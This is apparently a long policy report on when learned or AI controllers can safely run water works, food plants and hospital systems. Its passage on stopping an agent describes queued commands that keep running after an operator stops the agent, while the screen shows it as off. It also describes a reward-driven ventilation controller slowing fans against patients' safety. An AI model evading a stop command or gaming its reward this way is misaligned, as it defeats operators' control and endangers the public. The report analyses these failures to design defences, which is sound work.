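A leak can fail to trigger a pressure alarm. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated leak of 30.1 litres a second in a district of Amman, Jordan. The leak equalled a fifth of the district's normal demand, but pressure at the leak fell by only 3 centimetres of water. Changes in flow in 15 pipes revealed it instead.

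Those results need checking because the biggest increase in flow in any pipe was 2.3 litres a second. At least 14 pipes would have to meet at the leak to supply it, unless some reversed direction. A meter on the district's supply would be a simpler test, since inflow should rise by about 20%.

Overflow is usually the mildest of these hazards, because tanks have pipes to carry excess water away. A float switch or level sensor can close the inlet in time if engineers set it as in the earlier tank example, and an operator can close the valve by hand. But if the inlet stays closed, the tank will eventually run low. If the water stands at 4.23 metres, falls by 2 centimetres a minute and must stay above 2 metres for firefighting, somebody must restore the supply within about 111 minutes.

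### Walkerton's false records

In May 2000, heavy rain washed manure from a farm into a shallow well supplying Walkerton, an Ontario town of about 4,800 people whose waterworks used no AI. The bacteria overwhelmed the chlorine. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill.

Justice Dennis O'Connor, who led the public inquiry, concluded that continuous monitors for chlorine and turbidity (cloudiness) at the well would have prevented the outbreak. The operators used too little chlorine. They were supposed to measure chlorine every day but often did not, and they logged invented readings, usually 0.5 or 0.75 milligrams per litre.

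On 17 May a laboratory told the utility's manager that samples contained *E. coli*. The manager kept the results from health officials and assured them that the water was fine. The officials found out for themselves and on 21 May told residents to boil their water. O'Connor estimated that prompt disclosure would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses.

A separate analyser that could shut down the well would have worked even with those operators. Test results also need to reach the health authority without passing through the person they might embarrass. A model trained on the invented log would have learned that Walkerton's chlorine was nearly always adequate, and a test against the same log would have seemed to confirm it. Before training a model on old records, utilities should compare those records with independent samples.

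### Who could check the controller

The US Environmental Protection Agency counts about 150,000 public water systems, more than 97% of which serve 10,000 people or fewer. Of the roughly 50,000 community systems, which supply people year-round, more than half serve 500 people or fewer. If an independent model reviewer cost $150,000 a year, a town of 500 would pay $300 per resident each year. Systems that small could not afford effective challenge as banks practise it.

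Bochman, of the utility consultancy West Yost, argues in *AI Guardrails #3* that utilities should write and enforce their own rules for safe AI use before they install any AI, because they cannot count on the federal government or AI companies to do so. This reasoning is plausible, but a town with one part-time operator cannot follow the advice without help. Written guidance is coming, but someone will still have to run the tests. It will include a guide for the sector, announced in Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, and Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*, a book on AI agents due in January 2027.

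Sharing the reviewer is the most promising remedy. A hundred towns of 500 people would pay $3 per resident to share one reviewer. US rural water associations already send travelling technicians, called circuit riders, to help small systems, and someone reviewing models could work in a similar way. The reviewer could keep a common library of storms, thaws and sensor faults and test every new version against it. Each town would still need its own acceptance criterion and a test on its own water, because a good average could hide sites like the five Korean sewage works.

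Vendor certification could cover what is the same at every plant, such as whether the software keeps proper logs and obeys its limits. An international standard for designing and evaluating AI treatment plants has passed its draft vote and should be final in 2027, according to *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입* (주, 2026). K-water is leading work on the standard while selling its technology to plants in Vietnam, so buyers should check who does the evaluating, as well as what a certificate is for. The Hwaseong plant has a certificate from the Blue Dot Network (*Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*), but its stated benefits are for investors, and a small town could not use it to judge whether the controller can handle snowmelt.

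A regional control room could give small systems a qualified operator on duty overnight, which few can afford on their own. K-water already manages intake and pumping in three areas from one centre on the Han River, as A1-HRD describes. By the fan-out arithmetic, though, one operator can still step in at only a limited number of plants at once.

All three arrangements make simultaneous failure more likely. Suppose 40 plants each have a 1% chance a year of a bad software update. On average, 0.4 plants a year will receive one, whether they update separately or together. But if they share updates, a bad one reaches all 40 on the same day, when no neighbour has an operator, a generator or clean water to lend. The region should therefore install each update at one plant first and wait, ideally through a storm, before installing it at the others. Every plant also needs limits and a fallback that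 run on its own equipment, so that they keep working when the link to the control room fails.

### Stopping an agent that has already queued its commands

Language-model agents complicate the override because they can schedule work for later or pass it to other programs. *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다* (이, 2026) reports a project to add generative AI to the system that runs 44 K-water plants, on a closed network.

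In November 2026 the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky argued in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* that stopping an agent must also stop everything it has set in motion. Three weeks later, *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) gave a fuller version of the argument for broadband networks. It proposes a drill in which staff give an agent several harmless simulated changes and withdraw its permission halfway through. Without accepting a green light on the dashboard as proof, they then check independently that the queued actions stopped, the agent's credentials no longer work, delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

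Suppose an agent schedules eight increases of 0.1 milligrams per litre in the chlorine dose, 15 minutes apart, and an operator stops the agent after the third. If the schedule is stored in another program, the other five increases still happen, and the dose rises by a further 0.5 milligrams per litre while the screen shows the agent as off. Ordinary automation can also be slow to stop. In one IT product, according to Hitachi's *Processing when task execution is stopped*, a task normally ends only after the step in progress has finished.

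The PLC is the best place to enforce the stop, because every command has to pass through it. Engineers could give each agent session a number and have the PLC reject all commands from a cancelled session, including those that other programs send on its behalf. Each accepted setpoint could also expire after, say, 20 minutes unless the controller renewed it. If a setpoint expired, the PLC would return to its conventional dose. Tsipursky similarly wants credentials that expire and delegated tasks that inherit the same limits.

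Cancelling everything can also be dangerous, and this risk is missing from the argument. In the Amman simulation, the language model's report recommended isolating the leaking zone and then rerouting water from neighbouring zones. If an operator stopped an agent between those steps, the zone would have no supply. Engineers should therefore define a safe end point for each sequence, and the drill should interrupt the sequence at every step to see whether the plant reaches that end point.

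### Matching safeguards to functions

Human approval fits decisions that are rare and need local knowledge. Isolating part of a network is a good example, because an operator may know that a hospital depends on the main. Waiting for that operator does little harm. Fasha and colleagues calculate that a burst losing 10 litres a second wastes 9 cubic metres in 15 minutes. A wrong isolation is more serious, because it could leave a district without water for firefighting.

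Coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together, is a better place to start automatic dosing than chlorine, because settling tanks and filters come after it and turbidity meters can detect a mistake before the water leaves the plant. Daejeon began automatic coagulant dosing at one of its plants in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Coagulation mistakes can still get past the later stages, so the plant must be able to stop the supply when turbidity exceeds the limit. In Milwaukee in 1993, poorly treated lake water got through the filters carrying *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that chlorine barely affects, and made an estimated 403,000 people ill.

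| Function | Reasonable role for a learned controller | Safeguards it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Pump scheduling | Change schedules unattended | Separate level and pressure limits; a conventional schedule as fallback |
| Coagulant dosing | Set the dose unattended after supervised running through storms and algae | Turbidity shutdown; a dose table that staff check with laboratory tests |
| Chlorine dosing | Adjust the setpoint within a narrow range | Separate analyser and trip; a recalculated minimum; standby dosing pump; an engineer who certifies each version |
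| Leak detection | Alert staff and suggest a location | A flow meter that the model does not use |
| Closing valves to isolate a zone | Recommend only | Operator approval; a safe end point for every step |

A town without a continuous chlorine analyser, or without anyone who can reach the plant before its storage runs out, should keep to the advisory uses for now. It should first buy the analyser and an automatic shutdown, which would make the water safer even if the town never bought a learned controller.

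## Food: what would fit processing plants and growing systems

Dairies have had automatic protection of this kind for decades. Food rules also give factories a method for deciding where protection is needed. A factory can usually hold a doubtful batch in its warehouse, which a waterworks cannot do. Learned controllers should therefore be easier to introduce safely in food than in water, as long as factories do not use them for a few well-defined steps.

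### Finding the step that matters

Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022), from the United Nations' food-standards body, divides the hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) method into seven principles. A critical control point is a step where the factory must control a significant hazard. A critical limit is a measurable or observable value that separates acceptable from unacceptable food.

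| Principle | In a dairy |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria |
| Find the critical control points | Heating kills the bacteria, and no later step does |
| Set critical limits | At least 72 °C for at least 15 seconds |
| Monitor them | A thermometer reads the temperature continuously |
| Plan corrective actions | Send underheated milk back for reheating |
| Validate the plan, then verify that it works | Show that the limit kills the bacteria; test the equipment regularly |
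| Keep records | Store temperatures, faults and repairs |

Validation has a narrower meaning in food safety than in medicines manufacturing: evidence that a control measure can deal with the hazard if applied properly. Verification is evidence, beyond routine monitoring, that the measure is working or has worked as intended. For milk, validation shows that 72 °C for 15 seconds is enough, and verification shows that the milk received that treatment. The National Academies' *Scientific Criteria to Ensure Safe Food* traces the American pasteurization limits to studies of microbes in raw milk.

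If a learned controller only runs the heater and a separate device enforces the limit, the evidence for the limit does not depend on the controller. But if the model becomes the control measure, for instance by predicting when the centre of a pie is hot enough with no probe to confirm it, the factory would have to validate the model too. Codex Alimentarius calls for a review after any change that could affect food safety, so each retrained version would need one.

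### How a pasteuriser protects itself

In a continuous pasteuriser, a pump pushes raw milk through a heater and then along a holding tube, a pipe long enough to keep the milk hot for the required time. The federal rule, eCFR's *Mandatory pasteurization for all milk and milk products in final package form* (1987), allows several combinations of temperature and time, including 72 °C for 15 seconds and 89 °C for one second. FDA's *Grade "A" Pasteurized Milk Ordinance* (2023), a model text for states to adopt, describes how the equipment must work. Washington adopted it in Washington State Department of Agriculture's *WSR 25-23-037* (2025).

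A sensor at the end of the tube controls a diversion valve. If the milk is too cool or the power fails, the valve sends the milk back to the start. The regulator tests the temperature setting and seals it, so nobody can change it without breaking the seal. Inspectors test the thermometers at least every three months and the holding time at least every six. At the start of each day's run, operators record the temperatures at which the valve switches.

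That daily check makes the valve much less likely to fail when the dairy needs it. Suppose the valve develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average. If it were tested only every three months, it would fail on about 0.25% of the occasions when it was needed (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.25). For faults that the daily check reveals, the figure is about 0.003%.

The limit covers time as well as temperature. A tube that holds 50 litres keeps milk hot for an average of 18 seconds at a flow of 10,000 litres an hour. At 13,000 litres an hour, the average falls below 14 seconds, and the temperature sensor would not detect the change. The ordinance therefore requires a sealed maximum pump speed or a timing system based on a flow meter. Inspectors measure the holding time of the fastest-moving milk rather than the average.

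Many pasteurisers also save heat by using outgoing milk to warm incoming raw milk through thin metal plates. The dairy must keep the pasteurised side at a higher pressure so that, if a plate leaks, treated milk flows into the raw milk.

### Which computers may control the valve

FDA allows a computer to run these protections, but each continuous pasteuriser must have its own "public health computer", used only for its safety controls. Other computers may send it requests to run a pump or move a valve, but its program allows these only if the safety conditions hold. No other computer may command it, override it or put it on standby.

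The program must be stored in read-only memory behind a regulator's seal, and it must check every input at least once a second. FDA wants it short and limited in scope so that engineers can make it free of errors. A neural network with 300,000 weights could hardly qualify, but it could run on one of the computers that send requests.

The ordinance also restricts operators, who can divert milk by hand but cannot reach an override switch for the safety computer without breaking a seal. In a dairy, a human override is a safeguard only if it moves the plant towards its safe state, since one that sent underheated milk forward would be a hazard. Official advice on AI, however, generally treats a human override as a safeguard.

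These rules predate the current interest in learned control and seem stable. The Idaho State Department of Agriculture's *2025 PMO Changes* describes new wording on flow-meter timing and equipment tests but lists no change to the computer rules, although many of its entries are brief.

Under this arrangement, a learned controller could choose the heater's temperature, the flow below the sealed maximum, the order of products and the time for cleaning. If it let the milk get too cool, the valve would divert the milk and the dairy would lose production, but nobody would drink the underheated milk. Codex Alimentarius encourages factories to adjust a process when readings drift towards a limit, and a learned controller could do this well.

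Running very close to the limit would save little energy. Heating 10,000 litres an hour by 1.5 degrees less saves about 17 kilowatts, or under 2 if the outgoing milk already returns 90% of its heat. Running that close would also cause more diversions, which the dairy should treat as faults in the controller.

### Dangers the valve would miss

The valve enforces its limit even if the limit is wrong. In the 1950s, researchers found that the organism that causes Q fever could survive the treatment then in use, 30 minutes at 61.7 °C, so a pasteuriser that was working correctly could have let it through. American officials raised the temperature to 62.8 °C.

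The correct limit also depends on the product. The federal rule adds 3 °C if a milk product contains at least 10% fat or added sweetener, so chocolate milk needs 75 °C for 15 seconds. If a learned scheduler sent chocolate milk through a pasteuriser set to divert below 72 °C, the valve would let it through at 73 °C. The ordinance relies on the temperature chart to show that such products got the extra heat, but somebody may not read the chart until after the milk has left. A dairy could instead set the limit at 75 °C for everything, or have conventional software block any product that needs a higher limit than the current one.

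Some steps before the valve are also unsafe to hand over to a learned controller. Staphylococcus bacteria can produce toxins in badly refrigerated milk, and pasteurisation kills the bacteria but leaves the toxins. In 2000, more than 13,000 people in Japan fell ill after consuming Snow Brand dairy products. The company had used milk powder from a factory where a power cut had left milk warm for hours. A learned controller that saved electricity by letting raw milk warm up could do the same harm, and the pasteuriser's records would show no fault. The raw-milk tank therefore needs its own temperature limit, thermometer and alarm.

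Milk can also pick up bacteria after heating. In 1994, Schwan's ice cream gave an estimated 224,000 Americans salmonella, probably because tankers had carried raw egg before the pasteurised mix. No sensor in a pasteuriser could have detected that contamination. If a learned program assigns tankers, separate software should block any tanker without a cleaning record that suits its next load.

Heating does not make allergens safe either. The ordinance lets dairies add roasted nuts after pasteurisation, so a scheduler that skipped cleaning between almond and plain ice cream to save time could endanger someone with a nut allergy. Codex Alimentarius notes that factories rarely monitor allergen labels continuously. Conventional software could reject any schedule without a cleaning step between the two products, and a scanner could check every carton's code against the product on the line.

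### What greenhouse trials have measured

Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has run the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a contest in which programs grow a crop, four times. The crops were cucumbers in 2018, cherry tomatoes in 2020, lettuce in 2022 and dwarf tomatoes in 2024. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* gives a shortage of skilled growers as one motive. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) gives another, that events such as the pandemic can make farms hard to reach.

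*Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 contest, in which six programs each ran a 96-square-metre compartment. The teams had no access to their software from 15 September, and the last harvest was on 21 November, so the programs ran for up to 67 days, or about 19,000 five-minute control intervals, without anyone approving a setting. All six made a profit by the contest's formula. The best produced the equivalent of 45 kilograms per square metre a year, more than commercial growers get from tall cherry-tomato plants.

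This is good evidence that a greenhouse can run for weeks without a grower choosing its settings, but weaker evidence for learned control. The high yield came mainly from placing dwarf plants closer together. The teams did not have to disclose their code, so outsiders cannot tell how much of each program was learned. Staff still moved and harvested the plants by hand. The contest scored profit, not food safety, and a climate controller cannot affect much of what makes salad dangerous, such as dirty irrigation water.

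The programs sent most of their decisions as setpoints to a conventional climate computer, which ran the equipment. One setpoint was for carbon dioxide, which helps plants grow but harms people at high concentrations. The equipment could add at most 7.5 grams of the gas per square metre an hour, which would raise the concentration by about 830 parts per million an hour in a compartment five metres high with its windows shut. At that rate, the concentration would take more than five hours to reach 5,000 parts per million, a common workplace limit averaged over a shift. The low dosing capacity therefore protects people much as a small chlorine pump does. A greenhouse with bigger dosing equipment would need a separate gas alarm.

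*Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* reports that teams in the 2022 contest tested their programs on one lettuce crop in late winter and then competed in early summer, when conditions outside were very different. A grower who buys a controller after a single season's trial also risks relying on it in conditions where it has not been tested.

*Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) calls harm to crops from constraint violations a major barrier to practical use. Its controller is designed to maximize profit while keeping cumulative violations within a limit. That limit alone may not protect the crop. For example, an allowance of 20 degree-hours would cover 20 hours at one degree too hot, which tomatoes would survive, but also one hour at 20 degrees too hot, which could ruin them. A grower would also need a hard limit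 on temperature.

*RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2025) limits how far each setting can move in one step. This prevents abrupt changes but can delay urgent ones. A roof vent limited to opening by 10% every five minutes would take 50 minutes to open fully, so an emergency control should be able to bypass the limit.

### Drying and refrigeration

Suppliers sell predictive controllers for milk-powder dryers and refrigerated warehouses, mainly to raise output or save electricity. Output and energy figures are weak evidence of safety, because a dryer can save energy and still leave food damp enough for mould to grow. Codex Alimentarius lists moisture among the limits that factories cannot monitor continuously. A learned model could estimate moisture between samples and adjust the dryer, but the factory should base its decision to release the food on the samples, not the model's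 estimate.

Refrigeration leaves more time for a person to respond. If a cold store at 3 °C warms by a quarter of a degree an hour with its compressors off, it takes 16 hours to reach 7 °C, the milk ordinance's ceiling for many cold products. An on-call operator could respond in time, provided the alarm comes from a thermometer the controller does not use.

### Holding and recalling food

Under Codex Alimentarius guidance, a factory that misses a critical limit should set the affected food aside until somebody has assessed its safety. A record can then prevent harm even if nobody reads it until hours after the mistake, as with batch release in medicines.

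Detailed records also reduce the amount of food a business has to set aside after a fault. Dairies that keep electronic pasteurisation records must store readings at least every five seconds. At 10,000 litres an hour, each reading covers about 14 litres. If the records show that underheated milk got past the valve for ten minutes, the dairy has to find about 1,700 litres, plus any milk that has since mixed with it. If it has only a good morning reading and a bad evening one, it has to hold the whole day's production. Codex Alimentarius lets some small businesses record only their deviations, but a business with a learned controller should keep the ordinary readings too, because investigators may need them to find when a gradual fault began.

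Records are much less useful once the food has left the plant. If a quarterly test reveals a faulty thermometer, milk from the past three months may be suspect, and people will have drunk nearly all of it. The ordinance reduces this risk by making operators compare two thermometers every day. If a seal has to come off between inspections, a trained employee may test and reseal the equipment for up to ten working days, but must report how much milk the dairy processed in that time. If the equipment then fails the regulator's own test, the regulator may recall all of that milk.

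Holding food also costs money. Milk with a shelf life of 14 days loses 7% of that life each day it is held, whereas milk powder loses almost nothing. Some customers cannot wait for food to be released or replaced. In 2022, Abbott recalled infant formula and closed a factory in Michigan, which worsened a national shortage. A factory that supplies babies or patients should therefore have reserve stock or another producer to fall back on before it relies on holding and recall.

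### Where people should decide

Having people approve each setpoint would be a poor use of their time in most food factories, because a conventional device can enforce the critical limits faster and more reliably. People should instead approve new recipes, new model versions and new uses of a controller, and decide what happens to a doubtful batch. Codex Alimentarius recommends verification by someone other than the person who monitors the process.

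A factory could let a learned controller run unattended overnight if separate equipment enforced every limit the controller could affect, and if the night's production stayed in the warehouse until somebody had checked the records. If fresh food has to leave within hours, there is no time for that check, so the factory should either keep staff on the night shift or restrict the controller to tasks such as scheduling compressors, where separate alarms leave time to respond. Because the EU's AI Act leaves food off its infrastructure list, these conditions would have to come from food regulators or the retailers who buy the product.

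## Hospitals: what would fit building systems and bedside devices

Hospital buildings are missing from that list too. A hospital could let a learned controller run its ventilation without any outside body reviewing the program, but a company would need a medical-device regulator's permission before selling one that adjusted patients' insulin. Harm from ventilation may also be harder to detect. A bad insulin dose shows up on a glucose sensor within an hour or so, while nobody might ever connect an infection to a change in airflow.

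### Air that has to flow the right way

An airborne infection isolation room, such as one for a patient with tuberculosis, draws air in from the corridor so that germs do not drift out. A protective room, for a patient with almost no immune defences, pushes air out. One air change replaces a volume of air equal to the room's volume.

| Room | Direction of airflow | Total air changes an hour | Of which outdoor air |
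|---|---|---|---|
| Infection isolation | In | 12 | 2 |
| Protective | Out | 12 | 2 |
| Caesarean delivery | Out | 20 | 4 |

The first two rows come from an older design table published by the CDC, the US public health agency. The third comes from a draft amendment to Standard 170, the hospital ventilation standard of the American engineering society ASHRAE. The standard also sets a minimum pressure difference of 2.5 pascals for such rooms, which is the pressure under a quarter of a millimetre of water.

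If the air mixes perfectly and nobody releases more germs, the share left after *t* hours at *n* air changes an hour is e^(−*nt*). Clearing 99% of them therefore takes ln(100)/*n* hours, which is 23 minutes at 12 air changes and 46 minutes at six.

All this air costs money to move, heat and cool. A hospital uses just under three times as much energy as an office building, according to Engineered Systems' *ASHRAE 170 Update Standard Operating Procedure*. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so halving the airflow can cut fan power by seven-eighths. A controller rewarded only for saving energy would therefore learn to slow the fans, even though halving the airflow also doubles the concentration of germs around a patient who keeps releasing them.

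Hospitals can save some energy with little risk. The ASHRAE draft lets a caesarean delivery room run at a lower ventilation rate while it is empty. If staff used such a room for 50 hours a week and the fans ran at half flow for the other 118, fan energy could fall by about 60%. An ordinary occupancy switch can reduce the airflow. The trade magazine Medical Construction & Design advises engineers to ask nurses where to put the switch and when a room counts as empty. A learned controller that predicted occupancy from past schedules would save little more, and it could predict an empty room when staff needed it for an emergency caesarean.

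### How a controller could reverse the flow

An isolation room of 40 cubic metres with twelve air changes an hour extracts 480 cubic metres of air an hour. If the ducts supply 400, the other 80 come in from the corridor, and this inward flow keeps germs in the room. If the supply rises by more than a fifth while the extraction stays the same, air flows out into the corridor.

A learned controller could cause this without touching the room's fans. Suppose it raises the temperature of the air supplied to the whole floor to save on cooling. The thermostat in each room then opens the dampers, which increases the supply of air to the isolation room. Range limits on the supply temperature would not reveal the problem. The room needs its own pressure sensor and a conventional control loop that keeps the difference between extraction and supply constant, whatever the learned controller does.

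The alarm needs a short delay, because the pressure difference collapses whenever someone opens the door. Nurses can check the direction of airflow without relying on the sensor, by holding a smoke tube or a strip of tissue at the foot of the door. Operators approving a chlorine dose often have no such independent check.

The safe state when controls fail depends on the room. An isolation room's extract fan should keep running even if the supply fan stops, while a protective room needs the reverse. A kill switch that turned off all the fans would be wrong for both. Guideline Central's *Environmental Infection Control in Healthcare-Facilities* tells hospitals not to shut down ventilation in patient-care areas except for maintenance, repair, testing of emergency backup or construction.

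Clinicians cannot easily tell when ventilation goes wrong. In November 2019, Seattle Children's Hospital said that mould had infected 14 of its surgical patients since 2001, and that six of them had died. It now suspected the operating theatres' air-handling systems. Surgeons were in those rooms almost every day, but they could not see the spores, and the infections were spread over 18 years.

### Gas and power

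A hospital's oxygen supply has no safe off state. In April 2021, a leak at the storage tank of a hospital in Nashik, India, interrupted the supply for about half an hour, and at least 22 patients died. According to the *NFPA 99 Healthcare Facilities Code Compliance Guide*, oxygen should reach the outlets at 50 to 55 pounds per square inch. Conventional regulators hold that pressure well, so using a learned controller to adjust it would bring no benefit. The controller could usefully forecast demand and suggest when to order a delivery.

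The alarms already have some independence. An NFPA (2021) revision text for the US health care facilities code calls for at least two master alarm panels, in separate places, to monitor the source of supply and the pressure in the main lines. It also calls for alarms to restart automatically after a 10-second power loss, without false signals.

A hospital's backup power has to come on within ten seconds, according to ACHR News' *Testing Essential Health Care Campus Central Power Systems*. No person could approve the switchover in that time, and a conventional transfer switch makes it automatically. Isolation rooms and operating theatres must keep their ventilation and pressure throughout a power cut, according to Engineered Systems' *Mechanical Engineering Design for Hospitals*. If the learned controller runs on a server that takes three minutes to restart, conventional control loops have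 to maintain both without it for most of that time.

A learned controller could still schedule batteries or shift electrical loads to cheaper hours. Its reward would favour using up stored energy when prices are high, which is often when the grid is under strain and a power cut is more likely. The hospital should therefore set a minimum reserve of battery charge and generator fuel that the controller cannot use.

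Hospitals test this fallback more thoroughly than most waterworks do. The *Generator* page of the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, describes a monthly test of at least 30 minutes at 30% or more of the generator's rated load. The test must begin with a real or simulated loss of power, because warming up the generator first would hide a failure to start. These tests do not cover every cause of failure. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, flooding knocked out backup power at NYU Langone in New York, and staff carried patients down dark stairs while nurses ventilated newborns by hand.

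### Where learned ventilation might start

The best-documented results for learned control come from other buildings. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials on the cooling plants of two buildings. In the Indiana house described earlier, learned control cut the heat pump's energy use by about a fifth, but the house was less comfortable.

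A cooling plant would be a sensible first use in a hospital too, because it is several steps removed from the patient. If the learned controller let the chilled water get too warm, operating theatres would become warm and humid over minutes or hours, and a thermometer would show the change. Savings in an office do not carry over directly to a hospital. An office can reduce its fresh air when few people are in, but an isolation room needs all 12 air changes an hour even for a single patient. Hospitals also cannot recover heat as freely, because the 2013 version of ASHRAE's standard does not allow air from an isolation room to join the stream from which a building recovers energy.

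### Devices that adjust treatment by themselves

Some bedside devices already measure something in the patient, such as blood glucose or oxygen, and automatically adjust a drug, gas or other treatment in response. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers these devices, most of which follow fixed algorithms.

Insulin pumps have some of the best trial evidence. Control-IQ, a program in one such pump, predicts glucose half an hour ahead with a fixed formula and adjusts the insulin dose every few minutes. A six-month American trial published in 2019 randomly assigned 112 people with type 1 diabetes to Control-IQ and 56 to an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. The Control-IQ group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points,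 or about 2.6 hours a day.

Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. By the rule of three, 56 patient-years without an episode puts the rate below one in 19 patient-years. That is reassuring for one person, but it would still allow thousands of episodes a year among 100,000 users. If the pump loses its sensor signal for more than about 20 minutes, it goes back to the rate the user and doctor programmed.

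The iLet pump does learn in use. It starts from the patient's weight and keeps adapting its doses to that person, following rules engineers wrote in advance. In a 13-week trial of 326 people published in 2022, glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% among iLet users and stayed at 7.7% under standard care. There were 17.7 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 patient-years with the iLet and 10.8 without, but these rates come from only about ten episodes and three, too few to show whether the device caused the difference. If its sensor fails, the iLet can keep working for a limited time using what it has learned and finger-prick readings from the user.

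Trial results for automated ventilators depend on who was looking after the patients. SmartCare is a rule-based program that gradually reduces a ventilator's support as the patient recovers. In a European trial of 144 patients published in 2006, it cut the median time to wean patients off the ventilator from five days to three. A trial of 102 patients at one Australian hospital two years later found no such benefit. That unit had experienced specialist nurses, usually one per patient, who already adjusted the ventilators promptly. An automated device may therefore help most where staff are stretched and have the least time to supervise it.

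A French trial of 164 patients compared a fixed algorithm with anaesthetists who set the dose of propofol, a sedative, by hand. Both aimed for the same range on an index calculated from brain waves. The algorithm kept patients in that range 89% of the time, compared with 70% for the anaesthetists. The trial tested control of the index and was far too small to show whether the algorithm prevented rare disasters. An anaesthetist was present throughout and could take over, so the result is only weak evidence of how such a system would perform unattended.

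### What happened to Sedasys

Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine was an attempt to sedate patients with less supervision. It gave propofol to healthy adults having routine examinations of the bowel or stomach. The clinical team set the rate, and the machine monitored the patient's breathing, oxygen and responsiveness. To test responsiveness, it prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If it detected a problem, it reduced or stopped the drug. Propofol wears off within minutes, so stopping it usually moves the patient towards a safe state.

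In a trial of 1,000 patients, those on Sedasys had fewer and milder drops in oxygen than those who received the usual sedatives. But the comparison group did not get propofol from an anaesthetist, so the trial did not compare the machine with the specialist it might replace.

The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010, then approved it in 2013 only for light to moderate sedation, with an anaesthesia professional immediately available but not necessarily in the room. The machine could save money only if one professional covered several rooms. Doctors who preferred deeper sedation, or whose patients were sicker, still needed an anaesthetist for each case. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016, citing poor sales.

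Anaesthetists had opposed the machine and had income at stake, so the supervision rule was probably not the only reason the machine failed. The rule was reasonable because it required someone who could rescue a patient who stopped breathing, without requiring that person to approve each change of dose.

### Can clinicians take over?

Override ought to work better at a bedside than at an unstaffed waterworks because the people nearby are trained and can see the patient, though they may not know that anything is wrong. The FDA warns that a device can hold a reading steady while the patient deteriorates. For example, a ventilator might keep a patient's blood oxygen at 94% by raising the oxygen in the air supply from 30% to 80%. The blood-oxygen alarm would never sound, even though the patient's lungs were failing. The FDA therefore wants the display to show how much treatment the device has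 been giving, with alarms where necessary.

Taking over also requires information the device holds. An anaesthetist who takes control of a drug infusion needs to know how much the patient has already received. When automatic control resumes, the device needs a record of what the anaesthetist gave in the meantime, or it may repeat a dose. The FDA recommends passing this information in both directions.

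Stopping the device may not make the patient safe. Insulin keeps working for several hours after a pump delivers it, so a person who has had too much also needs sugar. If the pump stays off, someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours from too little insulin. The FDA suggests limiting the total dose, including insulin the body has not yet responded to. Such a limit can help prevent an overdose that an override would come too late to stop.

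If a ventilator fails, a nurse can disconnect it and squeeze air into the patient's lungs by hand, but this occupies one person per patient. If a faulty update stopped all 20 ventilators in a 20-bed unit with ten nurses, ten patients would have nobody to ventilate them by hand. Hospitals should therefore stagger updates, and a ventilator that loses its automatic mode should continue at fixed settings.

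The FDA asks manufacturers to design fallback modes around the user's reaction time and to verify that users can do what the fallback requires. This is a stronger test than Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to intervene. The agency also lists skill loss as a hazard, and the Polish endoscopists' results support this concern.

### Approving changes in advance

On machine learning specifically, the 2023 guidance recommends only that manufacturers describe the model, its training and how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. Companies with a learned controller should discuss their tests directly with the agency.

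For models that will change after sale, Congress gave the FDA a separate tool in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes later without a new application. The current advice is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025) devices, issued that August. A plan has three parts:

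- **Description of modifications.** The company lists a small number of specific changes, says how often it expects to make them, and states whether they will apply to every device or differ between hospitals.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. The pass marks come first, and the developers may not use the final test data for training.
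- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

The FDA wants companies to compare each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace. Suppose a model detects 95% of emergencies and each update may lose up to one percentage point against its predecessor. After five updates, the model could detect only 90%, though every update passed. Applying the same limit against the original would stop the decline at 94%. If an update fails its tests and the company can't resolve the failure, the company must record the result and leave the change out.

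Even an improvement can fall outside the plan. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that detects when a patient becomes unstable and finds that it can now predict instability. The company needs a new application before it can sell the software for that purpose. In another, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a clinician to enter. The retraining is for a group of patients named in the plan, but the company judges the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised, so it also needs a new application.

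The plan is more flexible than freezing a model for good, but a company can still keep each version fixed until the next has passed. The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, preferably with firm boundaries, and encourages early discussion of any plan for a life-supporting device. The draft medicines rules would prohibit learning in service for critical uses. When the FDA approves a plan, it approves a method before anyone has seen the model it will produce, so the plan depends heavily on honest testing by the manufacturer. The plan also does not carry the old version's record over to the new one.

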